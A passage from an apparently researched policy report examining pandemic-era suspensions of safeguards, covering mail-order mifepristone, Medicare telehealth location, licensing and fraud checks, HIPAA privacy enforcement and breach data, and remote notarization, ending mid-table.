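The American requirement was suspended in July 2020, restored by the Supreme Court in January 2021 and suspended again that April. None of these decisions responded to a change in complications, which makes the sequence a better natural experiment than most. Chief Justice John Roberts, for example, voted to restore the rule because he thought judges should defer to health officials during a pandemic.

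In December 2021, after reviewing published studies and its own adverse event reports, the FDA found no sign that complications from mifepristone differed between periods with and without enforcement. It concluded that in-person dispensing was no longer necessary, and in January 2023 it removed the requirement and let certified pharmacies supply the drug. As substitute safeguards, prescribers must still be certified and patients must still sign an agreement.

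The FDA's reports were a weak measure, however. Since 2016 the agency had required prescribers to report only deaths, so it learned of nonfatal complications mainly through voluntary reports. *Effectiveness and safety of telehealth medication abortion in the USA* (Upadhyay, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) provides better data from three online clinics. Among about 6,000 patients, 97.7% completed the abortion without further treatment and 99.8% had no serious adverse event. But the researchers had follow-up information for only about three-quarters of the patients, and the study had no in-person group.

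### The dispute over safety

Critics of mailed pills rely heavily on *The Abortion Pill Harms Women* (2025), a report by Jamie Bryan Hall and Ryan Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank that opposes abortion. They analyzed insurance claims for 865,727 mifepristone abortions from 2017 to 2023 and reported that 10.93% of patients had a serious adverse event within 45 days. The figure on the drug's label is below 0.5%. Hall and Anderson argue that clinical trials and providers' records miss patients who seek help elsewhere, and want the FDA to restore in-person dispensing.

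They have a point about missing patients, which also applies to the British cohort. Claims data can capture hospital visits that an abortion provider never hears about. But researchers who support access object that the report defines serious harm much more broadly. It counts many emergency visits and follow-up procedures that other researchers class as minor or expected, as well as ectopic pregnancies, which the drug does not cause.

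The headline figure is also weak evidence about dispensing because it combines patients who collected the pills in person with patients who received them by mail, and it covers more than three years before the first suspension. To show that the safeguard mattered, Hall and Anderson would need to find a higher rate among similar patients after the safeguard was lifted, using the same definition throughout.

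The legal fight is also about more than safety. States that ban abortion object that doctors elsewhere can mail pills to their residents, which an in-person rule would make much harder. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge by doctors who oppose abortion, because the doctors had not shown that the FDA's decisions injured them. The justices did not rule on whether the drug was safe, and several states have since pursued their own cases.

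American patients can still receive mifepristone by mail where state law allows it, while those cases and the FDA's safety review continue. For the dispensing part of the review, the most useful comparison would be between patients who receive the pills by mail and those who collect them in person. It would use hospital records for both groups and count ectopic rupture, transfusion, infection and routine follow-up care separately.

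## Limits on where and by whom telehealth could be given

Before 2020, two rules restricted even video visits that involved no controlled drugs. Medicare paid for a visit only if the patient was in an approved place, and state law generally required the clinician to be licensed in the patient's state.

Medicare paid for most telehealth services only if the patient joined by video from a clinic, hospital or similar facility in a rural area. It covered about 100 services on these terms, according to *Mandated report* (2023) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress. KFF reports that the clinician also had to have treated the patient within the previous three years. Doctors could still offer other video visits, but Medicare would not pay for them.

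MedPAC attributes this caution to uncertainty about quality and spending. Patients may ask for more visits than they need when they don't have to travel, and clinicians can fit more into a day. A doctor on video can't listen to a patient's chest, and a missed illness may end in a hospital stay. The location rule also made it harder to bill for visits that never happened, because the facility hosting the patient could charge Medicare its own fee ($26.15 in 2019), which usually left a second record of the visit.

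The licensing rule exists mainly to hold doctors accountable. A state medical board can investigate a complaint and revoke a license, but it has little power over a doctor it never licensed.

Patients and clinicians began using the new flexibility immediately. According to MedPAC, the number of people in traditional Medicare who used telehealth rose from 239,000 in 2019 to 14.2 million in 2020. The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), puts the number at about 6.4 million in 2025, or 23% of those who received any service that could be provided by telehealth. KFF describes recent use as nearly twice the pre-pandemic level, but its baseline is the first quarter of 2020, which includes the first weeks of the waiver. The number of users in 2025 was more than 25 times the number in 2019.

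### Quality, visits and spending

The Medicare waiver applied nationwide, so researchers have compared areas with high and low telehealth use. MedPAC divided the country into about 3,400 local hospital markets and compared the top third for telehealth use with the bottom third. In the second half of 2021, the top third had 679 telehealth visits per 1,000 people and the bottom third had 174. MedPAC used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups had changed since the second half of 2019.

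| Measure over six months | Low-use areas, 2019 to 2021 | High-use areas, 2019 to 2021 | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable hospital stays per 1,000 people | 25.40 to 17.89 | 23.54 to 17.42 | +1.63 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per 1,000 people | 46.22 to 37.73 | 36.05 to 27.74 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Clinician visits per person | 8.64 to 8.39 | 11.28 to 11.12 | +0.30 |
| Total cost per person | $6,139 to $6,367 | $6,672 to $6,930 | +$165 |

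"Avoidable" here means hospital use that timely outpatient care might have prevented, such as a diabetic crisis. A positive difference means that the measure ended up higher in high-use areas than the trend in low-use areas would predict. The extra visits and spending were each worth less than 3% of the 2019 level. Avoidable hospital stays are the worrying result, because they fell less where people used telehealth more. (One sentence in the report has this the wrong way round, but the figures are clear.)

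The pandemic could easily have produced a gap of that size. Avoidable stays had dropped by about a third nationwide as people kept away from hospitals, and 77% of people in high-use areas lived in cities, compared with 24% in low-use areas. The gap also shrinks from 1.39 stays to about 0.84 if the comparison uses percentages instead of absolute numbers. Trends in avoidable stays already differed between the two groups of areas before 2020, although the researchers considered the difference small. MedPAC concluded that telehealth was associated with little change in quality, slightly better access and slightly higher costs, and warned against interpreting these associations as cause and effect.

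The same research organization repeated the analysis with data from the second half of 2022, when the pandemic was disrupting care less. Rao, Gooptu and colleagues (2024), in *Updated Analysis*, found that high-use and low-use areas were too different to compare reliably. For telehealth other than mental health care, only a quarter of the outcomes passed the test for parallel trends. They therefore based their conclusions on medium-use areas, which were more similar to the low-use areas. The link between telehealth use and avoidable hospital stays disappeared in cities, and the rural comparison failed the trend test on that measure. In the comparisons that found a difference in clinician visits, areas with higher telehealth use now had 0.8% to 1.6% fewer.

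Total costs were about 2% lower in areas with medium use of telehealth for mental health care. But part of the saving came from nursing facilities and hospices, which video therapy is unlikely to affect, so the areas probably differed in some other way. The two studies' estimates point in opposite directions, which suggests that any true effect on visits or costs is smaller than the effect of choosing a different year and comparison group.

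*Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond Medicare at 3.04 million adults with public or private insurance. It compared the fifth of regions that used telehealth most in 2020, where it made up 40.7% of visits, with the fifth that used it least, where it made up 2.5%. After 2020, the high-use regions had 2.4% fewer visits than expected (confidence interval 8.1% fewer to 3.6% more) and 0.5% lower spending (confidence interval 13.1% lower to 13.9% higher).

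The result on visits is fairly strong evidence against a surge in unnecessary appointments. Mafi and colleagues also say their findings ease concerns about large spending increases, but that claim is too strong. An increase of 13.9% would be about $108 per person per month, and MedPAC's much smaller estimate is well inside the interval. The study also required continuous insurance from 2018 to October 2023, so it left out anyone who died during that period, and care in the last months of life is expensive.

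Studies of particular kinds of visit give more reason for caution. MedPAC describes a study of more than 40 million commercially insured adults, in which people who first sought help for a new acute problem by telehealth were more likely to need an emergency visit or hospital admission afterward than those seen in person. Among people with chronic conditions, telehealth users were less likely to need either. Patients choose how to be seen, so the groups may have differed from the start, but the pattern is plausible because an examination matters more for a new pain than for a review of blood pressure pills. The old Medicare rule restricted telehealth by the patient's location and did not distinguish between these kinds of visit.

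### Screening the first year's bills

*Medicare Telehealth Services During the First Year of the Pandemic* (2022), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined claims from about 742,000 providers who billed for telehealth between March 2020 and February 2021, looking for signs of fraud. Investigators helped design seven measures with very high thresholds. These flagged 1,714 providers, or 0.23%, who had received $127.7 million from traditional Medicare for telehealth. Eighteen providers exceeded two thresholds, so the counts below add up to slightly more than 1,714.

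| Billing pattern | Providers flagged | Median for all telehealth providers |
|---|---|---|
| Charged for both treating and hosting the patient in over 75% of visits | 672 | Not given |
| Always billed certain visits at the most expensive level | 365 | Not given |
| Billed telehealth on more than 300 days | 328 | 26 days |
| Billed traditional Medicare and a private Medicare plan for the same service over 20% of the time | 138 | Not given |
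| Averaged more than two hours per visit | 86 | 21 minutes |
| Billed for at least 2,000 patients | 76 | 21 patients |
| Ordered medical equipment for at least half of patients | 67 | 3% of patients |

A flag is only a reason to investigate, because the inspector general's staff analyzed claims without checking medical records and could not tell whether a visit had happened or whether the patient needed it. Some of the double charges may have been mistakes. Medicare also lets doctors bill for work by supervised staff under their own number, which can make one doctor seem to have treated more patients than is possible. The staff tried to allow for this in their measures, and some totals are still hard to explain innocently. One provider billed for more than 27,400 patients, or 75 a day if they worked every day of the year.

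The 0.23% is also a poor estimate of how common improper billing was. More than 5,700 providers charged both fees for the same visit at least once, but only 672 did so often enough to be flagged. The screen would miss modest overcharging, even if many clinicians did it. Clinicians in MedPAC's focus groups said telehealth visits were generally shorter than office visits, yet doctors billed the two at about the same mix of levels in 2021. However, KFF reports that the inspector general found clinicians generally complied with Medicare's requirements when they provided office-type visits by telehealth.

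Medicare also paused some other checks early in the pandemic, including medical reviews of claims, so any increase in fraud that year can't be attributed entirely to the location waiver.

### Which frauds needed the waiver

Several of the flagged practices were possible under the old rules. Doctors can bill every visit at the top level when patients come to the office, and the hosting fee existed before 2020. The best-known telehealth fraud, "telefraud", is also older. A marketer calls Medicare patients, and a doctor then orders braces, tests or drugs they don't need, often after a brief call or none at all. In April 2019, almost a year before the waiver, the Justice Department charged 24 people over such schemes, with losses of more than $1.2 billion. HHS OIG left telefraud out of its measures when it involved no bill for a telehealth visit. Totals for "telehealth fraud" that include such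 cases are weak evidence about the effects of the suspension.

Two kinds of fraud became easier. A provider could bill for an invented video visit to someone at home, with no hosting facility to contradict the claim. A doctor could also order medical equipment for patients without seeing them in person, because Medicare had separately waived that requirement in most cases. One flagged physician ordered more than $9 million of equipment for over 400 patients with whom the physician had no established relationship. The 2019 case shows that similar orders could get through before the pandemic, so the in-person requirement was at best a partial barrier. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the flagged billing the old rules would have stopped.

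Targeted checks seem a better response to these frauds than sending every patient back to a rural clinic. According to KFF, MedPAC has recommended closer scrutiny of clinicians who bill for unusually large amounts of telehealth, and an in-person visit before Medicare pays for expensive equipment or tests. The inspector general also asked CMS to identify telehealth companies in its data, because at least 41 flagged providers seemed to work with such companies but investigators had to guess this from names. CMS said it had ways to help identify the companies and would consider whether it needed more. It explicitly accepted only one of the inspector general's five recommendations, which was to follow up on the flagged providers.

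### Doctors licensed in another state

All 50 states and Washington, DC, temporarily let out-of-state clinicians treat their residents by telehealth. Medicare waived its own licensing requirement wherever the state had done so. These clinicians generally still held a license in their home state, so the licensing board there could discipline them. But a patient with a complaint might have to find that board, and it might have less interest in harm done in another state.

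Most patients never used this freedom. MedPAC found that clinicians in other states provided 5.1% of Medicare telehealth services in 2020 and 6.0% in 2021. The share ranged from 1.4% in California to 31% in Wyoming and 46% in Washington, DC, whose suburbs lie in Maryland and Virginia. Many of Washington's out-of-state visits may therefore have been with a clinician a few miles away. *From Expansion to Expiration*, a review of research on telehealth in primary care, reports that the federal waivers immediately benefited people near state borders.

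There is very little evidence on complaints and discipline. Congress asked MedPAC to examine care across state lines, and the commission could count the visits from doctors' bills, but Medicare claims do not include complaints. Some states did not require visiting clinicians to register, so their boards may not have known who was treating their residents. Statements that the license waivers caused no harm are therefore based largely on a lack of records.

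States ended their licensing waivers at different times, and fifteen still had one in April 2022. If boards had recorded which complaints concerned clinicians working under a waiver, researchers could have compared states as each one restored its rule. Most states have gone back to requiring a license, sometimes with an easier way to get one. Under an interstate compact, for example, member states agree on common standards and either recognize one another's licenses or speed up applications.

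### The lapse of autumn 2025

During the lapse in the Medicare waiver, the location rule returned for everything except behavioral and mental health care, according to AAPP's *Telehealth During the Federal Shutdown* (2025). Congress had permanently exempted that care in earlier laws, so the patients at risk of losing visits were mostly those with physical illnesses. The exemption protected the heaviest users of telehealth. From 2021 to 2023, more than 45% of visits for mental health conditions took place by telehealth, compared with 3.3% of other visits, according to national survey data in HealthDay's *Use of telehealth much greater for mental health versus non-mental health conditions* (2026).

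Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*, used records from health systems nationwide to compare the first 17 days of October with the previous three months. Telehealth's share of office visits fell by 24% among people in traditional Medicare. DEA and HHS appear to have cited this figure when they extended the controlled-drug suspension, although it measures the fall in telehealth's share of visits, not in the number of telehealth visits. Telehealth had been about 5% of outpatient visits, so a fall of that size would affect roughly 12 visits in every 1,000.

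The share also fell by 13% among people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, whose plans could keep paying for telehealth at home. They are a rough comparison group, and subtracting their fall from the one in traditional Medicare leaves about 11 percentage points attributable to the lapse. That estimate may be too low, because some clinics probably cut back telehealth for all their Medicare patients without checking which plan each had. Across both groups, telehealth use fell by nearly 40% or more in several states, including Florida, New York and Washington.

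Providers were reacting to the risk of not being paid. PBS's *Medicare patients go without needed treatment as government shutdown disrupts telehealth* reported that CMS had not forbidden the visits but would not promise to cover them later. The American Telemedicine Association estimated that about 30% of hospitals and health systems had stopped offering Medicare telehealth, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems pause Medicare telehealth visits during government shutdown*. Johns Hopkins kept existing appointments for two weeks and held back the bills, then told Medicare patients on October 16 to book new visits in person, according to Michigan Public (2025). The researchers' data end one day later, so the full effect of the six-week lapse may have been larger than they measured.

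The lapse tested the safeguard in reverse, by bringing it back, but has shown little so far. Mehrotra and colleagues measured where visits took place, but their data can't show whether patients who lost a video visit went to the office instead or had no visit at all. They also didn't look at hospital stays, spending or fraud. Alliance for Connected Care's *Medicare Telehealth Impact Statements* (2026) quotes a patient who missed an immunologist's appointment and was left without an order for treatment. The group campaigns for telehealth and chose its examples, so the examples show that the lapse hurt some people but not how many. Medicare claims could answer more of these questions, but any effect on health or spending will be hard to detect after only six weeks, especially since many doctors kept offering telehealth because they expected Congress to pay them eventually.

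Congress did pay them, and *Update on Medicare telehealth claims processing* (Solis, 2025) told practices to submit the claims they had held. The November law was another short extension. Lawmakers had renewed the waiver for two years in December 2022, before receiving the MedPAC study they had ordered. They renewed it again for three months in December 2024 and for six months in March 2025. According to Palma's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026*, President Trump signed the current extension, which runs through 2027, on February 3, 2026.

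ASHA (2026), the association for speech and hearing professionals, points out that the new expiry date no longer coincides with a government funding deadline, so a budget dispute is less likely to cut off telehealth by accident. If Congress does nothing, the location rule will return in January 2028, and patients receiving mental health care by video will also need periodic in-person visits. Congress passed the in-person requirement in 2020 and has repeatedly postponed it. A Senate bill, the CONNECT for Health Act, would abolish the location limits, but KFF reported in March 2026 that the bill had not been scheduled for a vote.

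## Privacy and security rules for video visits

Even when Medicare would pay for a video visit, the doctor needed an app that complied with HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law. In March 2020 many patients had FaceTime, Skype or Zoom on their phones, but a doctor who used the ordinary versions of these apps risked a fine.

Doctors who hold video visits have duties under three HIPAA rules. The Privacy Rule limits who may see or hear a patient's information and what they may do with it. The Security Rule requires doctors to assess the risks to electronic information and protect against them. The Breach Notification Rule requires doctors to tell patients and the federal health department (HHS) when information leaks.

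Providers must also sign a contract with any company that handles patient information for them, including a video company. HIPAA calls such a company a business associate. The contract limits what the company may do with the information and requires it to keep the information safe. According to GAO's *Medicare Telehealth* (2022), Apple won't sign one for FaceTime, so providers couldn't use the app for most medical visits.

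### What HHS stopped penalizing

On March 17, 2020, the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA, announced that it would not penalize providers who broke the rules while offering telehealth in good faith. HHS named FaceTime, Facebook Messenger, Google Hangouts, Zoom and Skype as apps providers could use, even without a contract. Visits did not have to concern COVID-19, so a doctor could look at a sprained ankle over FaceTime and a therapist could hold a session on Skype.

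A provider who followed OCR's terms would face no HIPAA penalty even if a hacker exposed a patient's session, according to HHS's *FAQs on Telehealth and HIPAA during the COVID-19 nationwide public health emergency*. But providers could not use services designed for public viewing, such as TikTok, Twitch and Facebook Live. OCR still expected them to hold visits in private places, and it did not protect insurers that only paid for the visits.

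Providers also lost the protection if they acted in bad faith. HHS's *What may constitute bad faith in the provision of telehealth* gives examples such as fraud, identity theft, selling patient data, and using it for marketing without authorization.

The suspension expired with the public health emergency on May 11, 2023, but OCR gave providers another 90 days to comply, until August 9. According to the Federal Register (2023), OCR will not penalize violations that the suspension covered, even if it learns of them later.

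### What could go wrong on a call

| Possible harm | Duty meant to prevent it | Penalties during the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intercepts the call | Security Rule: assess the risks and protect the transmission | Dropped |
| The video company leaks or reuses recordings, messages or images | Contract with the company | Dropped |
| A stranger joins the call or overhears it | Privacy Rule precautions, and access controls under the Security Rule | Dropped |
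| The provider sells patient data or uses it for marketing | Privacy Rule: get the patient's authorization | Kept |
| Nobody tells the patient about a leak | Breach Notification Rule | Dropped |

OCR reassured providers that the apps it allowed typically used end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people on a call decode it, but this was not true of Zoom. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with Zoom in November 2020, it alleged that the company had promised end-to-end encryption since at least 2016 while keeping keys that could give Zoom access to customers' meetings. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps*, a review of hospital security, also warns that Zoom and Skype lacked such encryption.

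The weaker encryption doesn't mean that anyone listened in. The suspended rules would not necessarily have fixed it, because HIPAA does not require end-to-end encryption. It requires providers to consider encrypting patient information and to do so where appropriate. Zoom had made the same promise in guides for its health care customers years before the suspension, and the contract requirement had not exposed the problem.

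The contract mattered more for what a company could do with the information it held. GAO found that without one, only the company's own privacy policy protected patients. In March 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that Zoom's iPhone app was sending details such as the phone's model and an advertising identifier to Facebook. Zoom removed the code within days. The data did not include what people said in meetings, but a patient would not have expected a medical visit to involve Facebook.

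Intruders were also disrupting Zoom meetings that spring, until the company turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default in April. OCR had defined acceptable apps as those that admit only the intended participants by default.

Nobody knows how many visits relied on the suspension. In a 2020 survey of nearly 1,600 providers, which GAO cites, 34% used Zoom, about 29% used audio-only calls, 28% used Doxy.me and 18% used FaceTime, with some using more than one. Doxy.me offers HIPAA contracts, and Zoom offers them for its health care version, so many providers using these two services may have been complying with the contract requirement, but those using FaceTime were not.

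### Forty-three complaints

OCR received 43 complaints about privacy and security in telehealth visits between March 2020 and December 2021, according to GAO.

| Complaint | Number |
|---|---|
| A third party was present, such as a stranger walking behind the clinician | 17 |
| The provider shared the patient's information without permission | 13 |
| The patient overheard or saw another patient's information | 7 |
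| The provider used a platform that did not meet HIPAA requirements | 6 |

OCR also received seven data breach complaints about telehealth, which affected 20 people in total.

These numbers are tiny. Medicare patients alone received more than 53 million telehealth services between April and December 2020. OCR received 27,182 HIPAA complaints of all kinds in 2020, according to Health Law Advisor's *HHS OCR Issues Annual HIPAA Reports to Congress*, and more than 34,000 in 2021, according to JD Supra. Fewer than one in a thousand of these complaints were about telehealth.

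Most of the 43 complaints also had little to do with the choice of app. A contract with a video company would not prevent problems such as a colleague walking behind the doctor during a visit. The six complaints about platforms alleged that providers were using noncompliant tools, which put information at risk, but GAO does not report any misuse of that information.

However, patients complain only about what they notice. They can see a stranger in the doctor's office, but they can't see a company analyzing their call records or a hacker copying a stored image. Patients who knew about the suspension also had less reason to report a doctor for using FaceTime, since OCR had publicly allowed it. The complaints are reasonable evidence that obvious intrusions were rare, but almost no evidence about how common hidden ones were.

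### The missing breach reports

Breach reports would normally help fill that gap, but OCR had also stopped penalizing failures to make them. HHS's *Which parts of the HIPAA Rules are included in the Notification* lists the Breach Notification Rule alongside the Privacy and Security Rules. A clinic that discovered a video visit had leaked still had a legal duty to tell the patient, but it did not risk a HIPAA fine if it failed to do so in good faith. The seven breach complaints show that some incidents reached OCR, but there is no way to tell how many did not.

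The missing contracts made this worse. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) describes the usual chain of reporting, in which a business associate that discovers a breach must notify the provider, which is responsible for notifying patients and HHS. A company that supplies a free calling app may not even know that a particular call was a medical visit. If it never tells the clinic about a leak, even a conscientious clinic won't know to report it.

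Breach reports from the rest of health care are more reliable because the suspension covered only telehealth. A hospital that hid the theft of its billing records could still face a penalty. OCR publishes a list of every reported breach that affects at least 500 people, and the table draws on two studies of that list. The totals and business associate shares come from Ignatovski. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) provides the ransomware counts, and its yearly totals differ slightly from Ignatovski's after 2021. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organization's data and demand payment to release it.

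| Year | Large breaches | Involving a business associate | Ransomware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 511 | 23.3% | 72 |
| 2020 | 663 | 39.8% | 203 |
| 2021 | 715 | 35.4% | 222 |
| 2022 | 719 | 35.3% | 204 |
| 2023 | 741 | 37.5% | 165 |
| 2024 | 535 | 32.5% | 61 (to October) |

Large breaches rose by 152, or 30%, in 2020, and ransomware accounted for 131 of the increase. Ransomware attacks typically hit an organization's servers, and criminals were targeting hospitals in many countries that year, so the increase is weak evidence that suspending the security rules did serious damage. All other large breaches rose by only 21, or about 5%.

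Attacks on companies with many clients explain the jump in breaches involving business associates better than video visits do, even though OCR had just stopped penalizing providers for using video companies without contracts. Business associates include billing firms, cloud storage and many other services, and one attack on such a company can lead many of its clients to file separate reports. That happened in 2020, when criminals attacked Blackbaud, whose fundraising software many hospitals used. A calling app with no contract would probably not appear in the reports as a business associate.

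If missing contracts had caused the jump, the share should have fallen back toward its 2019 level after the suspension ended in August 2023. It was still 32.5% in 2024, and the incomplete figure for 2025 is 43.3%. Ignatovski did not test what caused the increase but lists cloud computing, ransomware and changes in reporting among the possible causes.

Large breaches are also the wrong place to look for most leaks from video visits, because intercepting one call exposes one patient. OCR received 66,509 reports of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people in 2020. Relias Media's *Breach Report Reveals 61% Increase in Breaches Affecting 500+* says that reports of all sizes fell by 4% that year. (The 61% in its title comes from OCR's annual report to Congress, which implies about 407 large breaches in 2019, not the 511 on the public list.)

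That 4% fall is not very reassuring. Medicare patients used about 14% fewer services of all kinds between April and December 2020 than in the same months of 2019, so clinics had fewer chances to mislay a record or send it to the wrong person. Reports per visit may have risen. Neither the published totals nor the two studies separate video visits from other care, so they can't show whether small leaks became more common when doctors switched to ordinary apps. But they make it unlikely that the suspension caused many very large breaches.

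### Patient data sent to advertisers

The best-documented privacy failures in telehealth during these years involved advertising. In February 2023 the FTC accused GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and telehealth, of sharing information about users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook, Google and other companies. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. A month later, the FTC announced a $7.8 million settlement with BetterHelp, an online counseling service. The agency alleged that BetterHelp had given customers' email addresses and information from a health questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and others.

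Cerebral, an online mental health company, agreed in April 2024 to pay more than $7 million. According to the FTC, tracking tools on its website and apps had sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The complaint also covered other matters, such as making subscriptions hard to cancel.

The suspension probably did not cause any of these failures, because all three companies' conduct had started before OCR announced it. The FTC dated GoodRx's conduct to at least 2017, and BetterHelp's refunds went to people who had paid for its services from August 2017 onward. Cerebral told patients it had used tracking tools since it began operating in October 2019.

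The suspension did not permit this kind of sharing. The FTC cases mainly concerned information that people gave to websites and apps outside the video call. For providers subject to HIPAA, OCR listed using patient data for marketing without authorization as an example of bad faith. The FTC also brought its cases under consumer protection laws that OCR had no power to suspend.

Suspending rules other than HIPAA may have indirectly increased the number of patients whose data reached advertisers. The pandemic sent many more people to online clinics, and Cerebral grew while the DEA was letting clinicians prescribe controlled drugs without an in-person examination. But restoring HIPAA penalties for video calls would not have removed the trackers from Cerebral's website.

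The cases also show how long hidden sharing can last. BetterHelp's customers could not easily discover what Facebook was receiving, and the FTC acted more than five years after the start of the refund period. If a video company had misused data from medical calls in 2020, a complaint count that ends in December 2021 could easily have missed it.

### Was the suspension too broad?

In *COVID-19 and HIPAA* (2020), Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant, and Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, a research group, examined the suspension six months after it began. They accept that telehealth needed immediate help and that most providers could not have completed the usual security reviews in time, and they call OCR's decision "a fair professional judgment." But they object that OCR could have made the suspension narrower and had not prepared for an emergency it should have foreseen.

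They thought it unclear whether OCR had suspended breach reporting, and saw no good reason for it to do so. OCR's guidance had confirmed in March that it had, which makes their objection stronger. A doctor may need weeks to choose a secure video service and negotiate a contract, but reporting a known leak takes no new technology. OCR could therefore have kept the reporting duty without making doctors wait to see patients by video. Keeping it would also have left a much better record of what happened.

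Gellman and Dixon also question whether OCR had the legal power to act. In 2004 Congress allowed HHS to waive penalties for five specific privacy requirements during an emergency, for a limited time at affected hospitals. By listing only five, Congress arguably ruled out waiving penalties for the rest. They add that Congress gave HHS no wider power in its main pandemic relief law of March 27, 2020. They describe that law as passing before OCR's announcements, but OCR had announced the telehealth suspension ten days earlier, so Congress may have had no objection to it. They reach no firm conclusion about OCR's legal power, and note that courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule.

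The case for the suspension rests on speed and cost. *Telehealth Solutions for In-hospital Communication with Patients Under Isolation During COVID-19* describes a health system whose staff needed a way to talk to isolated patients. They compared four free apps and chose FaceTime, partly because it was easy to set up and let them hide the device's settings from patients. The iPads were donated or repurposed, so the equipment cost nothing either. Five of the 26 provider groups that GAO interviewed said small practices could struggle to pay for a compliant platform.

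That argument was strong in spring 2020 but weakened over the next three years. By January 2021, OCR's notice listed ten products or product families whose vendors said they complied with HIPAA and would sign contracts. OCR could have set an earlier deadline for switching to one of them. Its officials told GAO that ending the suspension before the emergency was over would cause confusion. That is a reason to give providers plenty of warning, but hardly a reason to wait until 2023.

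OCR also put little in place of the suspended duties. It encouraged providers to turn on every available privacy setting and warn patients about the risks, but it supplied no wording for the warnings, and HHS did not track whether providers gave them. On June 26, 2020, members of Congress from both parties asked for a security analysis of the noncompliant tools. They had not received a formal response when Fisher Phillips' *The Intersection of Technology and Patient Privacy in the COVID-19 Landscape* discussed the request.

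### Back to the old rules

OCR restored the old requirements unchanged. Doctors who had been using FaceTime had to find a company willing to sign a contract, while those already using a compliant service could continue. HHS (2023) described the extra 90 days as time for providers to make any changes they needed.

In September 2022, GAO recommended that OCR help providers explain the privacy risks of video visits to patients in plain language. OCR agreed and published the guidance on October 18, 2023, ten weeks after the suspension fully ended.

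No one seems to have published a count of how many providers changed apps, signed contracts or gave up video visits. OCR would have trouble producing one. Its officials told GAO that they can't demand to see a provider's contracts unless they are already investigating that provider. Some doctors may still be using FaceTime, and OCR might not find out until a patient complains.

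## Appearing in person before a notary or a witness

From March 2020, governors also let notaries use video to witness signatures on deeds, mortgages and powers of attorney. That September, ministers in England and Wales let witnesses watch the signing of a will by video.

An ordinary notarization has five steps, each guarding against a different fraud. The signer first appears before the notary, so a forger can't mail in a signed deed and has to face an official who may later testify. The notary then checks the signer's driver's license or passport to catch impostors, unless the notary already knows the signer.

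While they talk, the notary also judges whether the signer is willing and understands the document. According to JD Supra, an owner may have signed a deed earlier but must still confirm in front of the notary that the signature is genuine and that they signed freely. This step is the most likely to stop a relative who is pressuring an elderly owner to give away a house.

Next the notary signs and adds a seal, which makes the notarization harder to fake. Finally, in most states, the notary writes an entry in a journal, which gives investigators a lead if someone later disputes the document. California notaries also take a thumbprint for some real estate documents.

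All of these steps can fail. The National Notary Association's *Remote online notarizations will reduce real estate fraud*, an opinion article by Timothy Reiniger, who worked on the first state law allowing remote notarization, concedes that a good fake ID can fool a careful notary. Criminals have also copied notaries' seals from publicly filed documents. A forger who uses a copied seal never meets a notary, so the personal appearance rule doesn't stop them.

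### Three ways to notarize

| Step | In person | Emergency video version | Permanent remote online notarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Same room | Video call, in some states over Zoom or FaceTime | Video call on a notarization platform |
| Identity | Notary handles the ID or knows the signer | Signer holds an ID up to the camera, or notary knows the signer | Notary knows the signer, a credible witness vouches for them, or outside services check their identity |
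| Willingness and capacity | Notary sees the signer and anyone else in the room | Notary sees only what the camera shows | Notary sees only what the camera shows |
| Document and seal | Usually ink on paper | Often ink on paper, with a copy sent to the notary | Electronic document with a digital certificate |
| Record | Journal in most states | Journal, and in many states a recording | Recording, usually with a journal |

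Under the emergency rules, the signer typically signed on paper during an ordinary video call and sent a copy to the notary, who then signed and sealed it. Anyone with a webcam and a scanner could do this. But a notary can't feel or tilt a license on a screen, and the pages that arrive may not be the ones the signer held up. Several states therefore told notaries to confirm that both people were looking at the same document.

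The permanent version has stronger identity proofing, which means checking that people are who they say they are. The platform's software examines an image of the ID for signs of forgery. The signer may also have to answer questions drawn from databases, such as the name of a street where they once lived. These questions protect less well against a thief who has researched the owner, as Reiniger says deed thieves do.

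*Preventing Notary Fraud* (Silberstein, 2024) explains how a digital certificate replaces the ink seal. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document, and encrypts it with a private key that only the notary should have. When someone opens the document, their software computes the hash again, decrypts the original hash with the notary's public key and compares the two. If they match, the document has not changed since someone with the notary's key sealed it.

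Silberstein, who works for Proof, a company that sells online notarization, acknowledges that most states required little more than a password to protect the private key, and that none had a public registry where a buyer could look up a notary's certificate. A forger can also avoid the certificate by using a copied ink seal, as long as recording offices still accept paper deeds. Even if each remotely notarized document were safer than one notarized the old way, that fraud could continue.

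Neither video version lets the notary see the whole room, as meeting in person does. If a woman is signing over her house, her son could stand behind the laptop, where the notary can't see him and so wouldn't know to ask him to leave. A recording may later help a court decide whether she seemed confused or frightened, but she may have lost the house by then.

### What governors required in exchange

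Twenty-two states had passed remote notarization laws by early April 2020, though some were not yet in force or still needed regulations, according to Mayer Brown's *Borrower, Don't Lend Me A Hand* (2020). A dozen or more states without such laws had issued emergency orders, and most of the orders the law firm describes added new conditions. The table lists five of them.

| State | Identity check | Recording | Other conditions |
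|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Notary validates the signer's identity and location | None listed | Notary must be a lawyer, work under a lawyer or title agent, or work for a financial institution |
| Colorado | Personal knowledge, government ID or a credible witness | Kept 10 years | Both people in Colorado; signer sends a copy the same day |
| Connecticut | Personal knowledge or satisfactory evidence shown on video | Kept 10 years | Only lawyers may conduct remote real estate closings |
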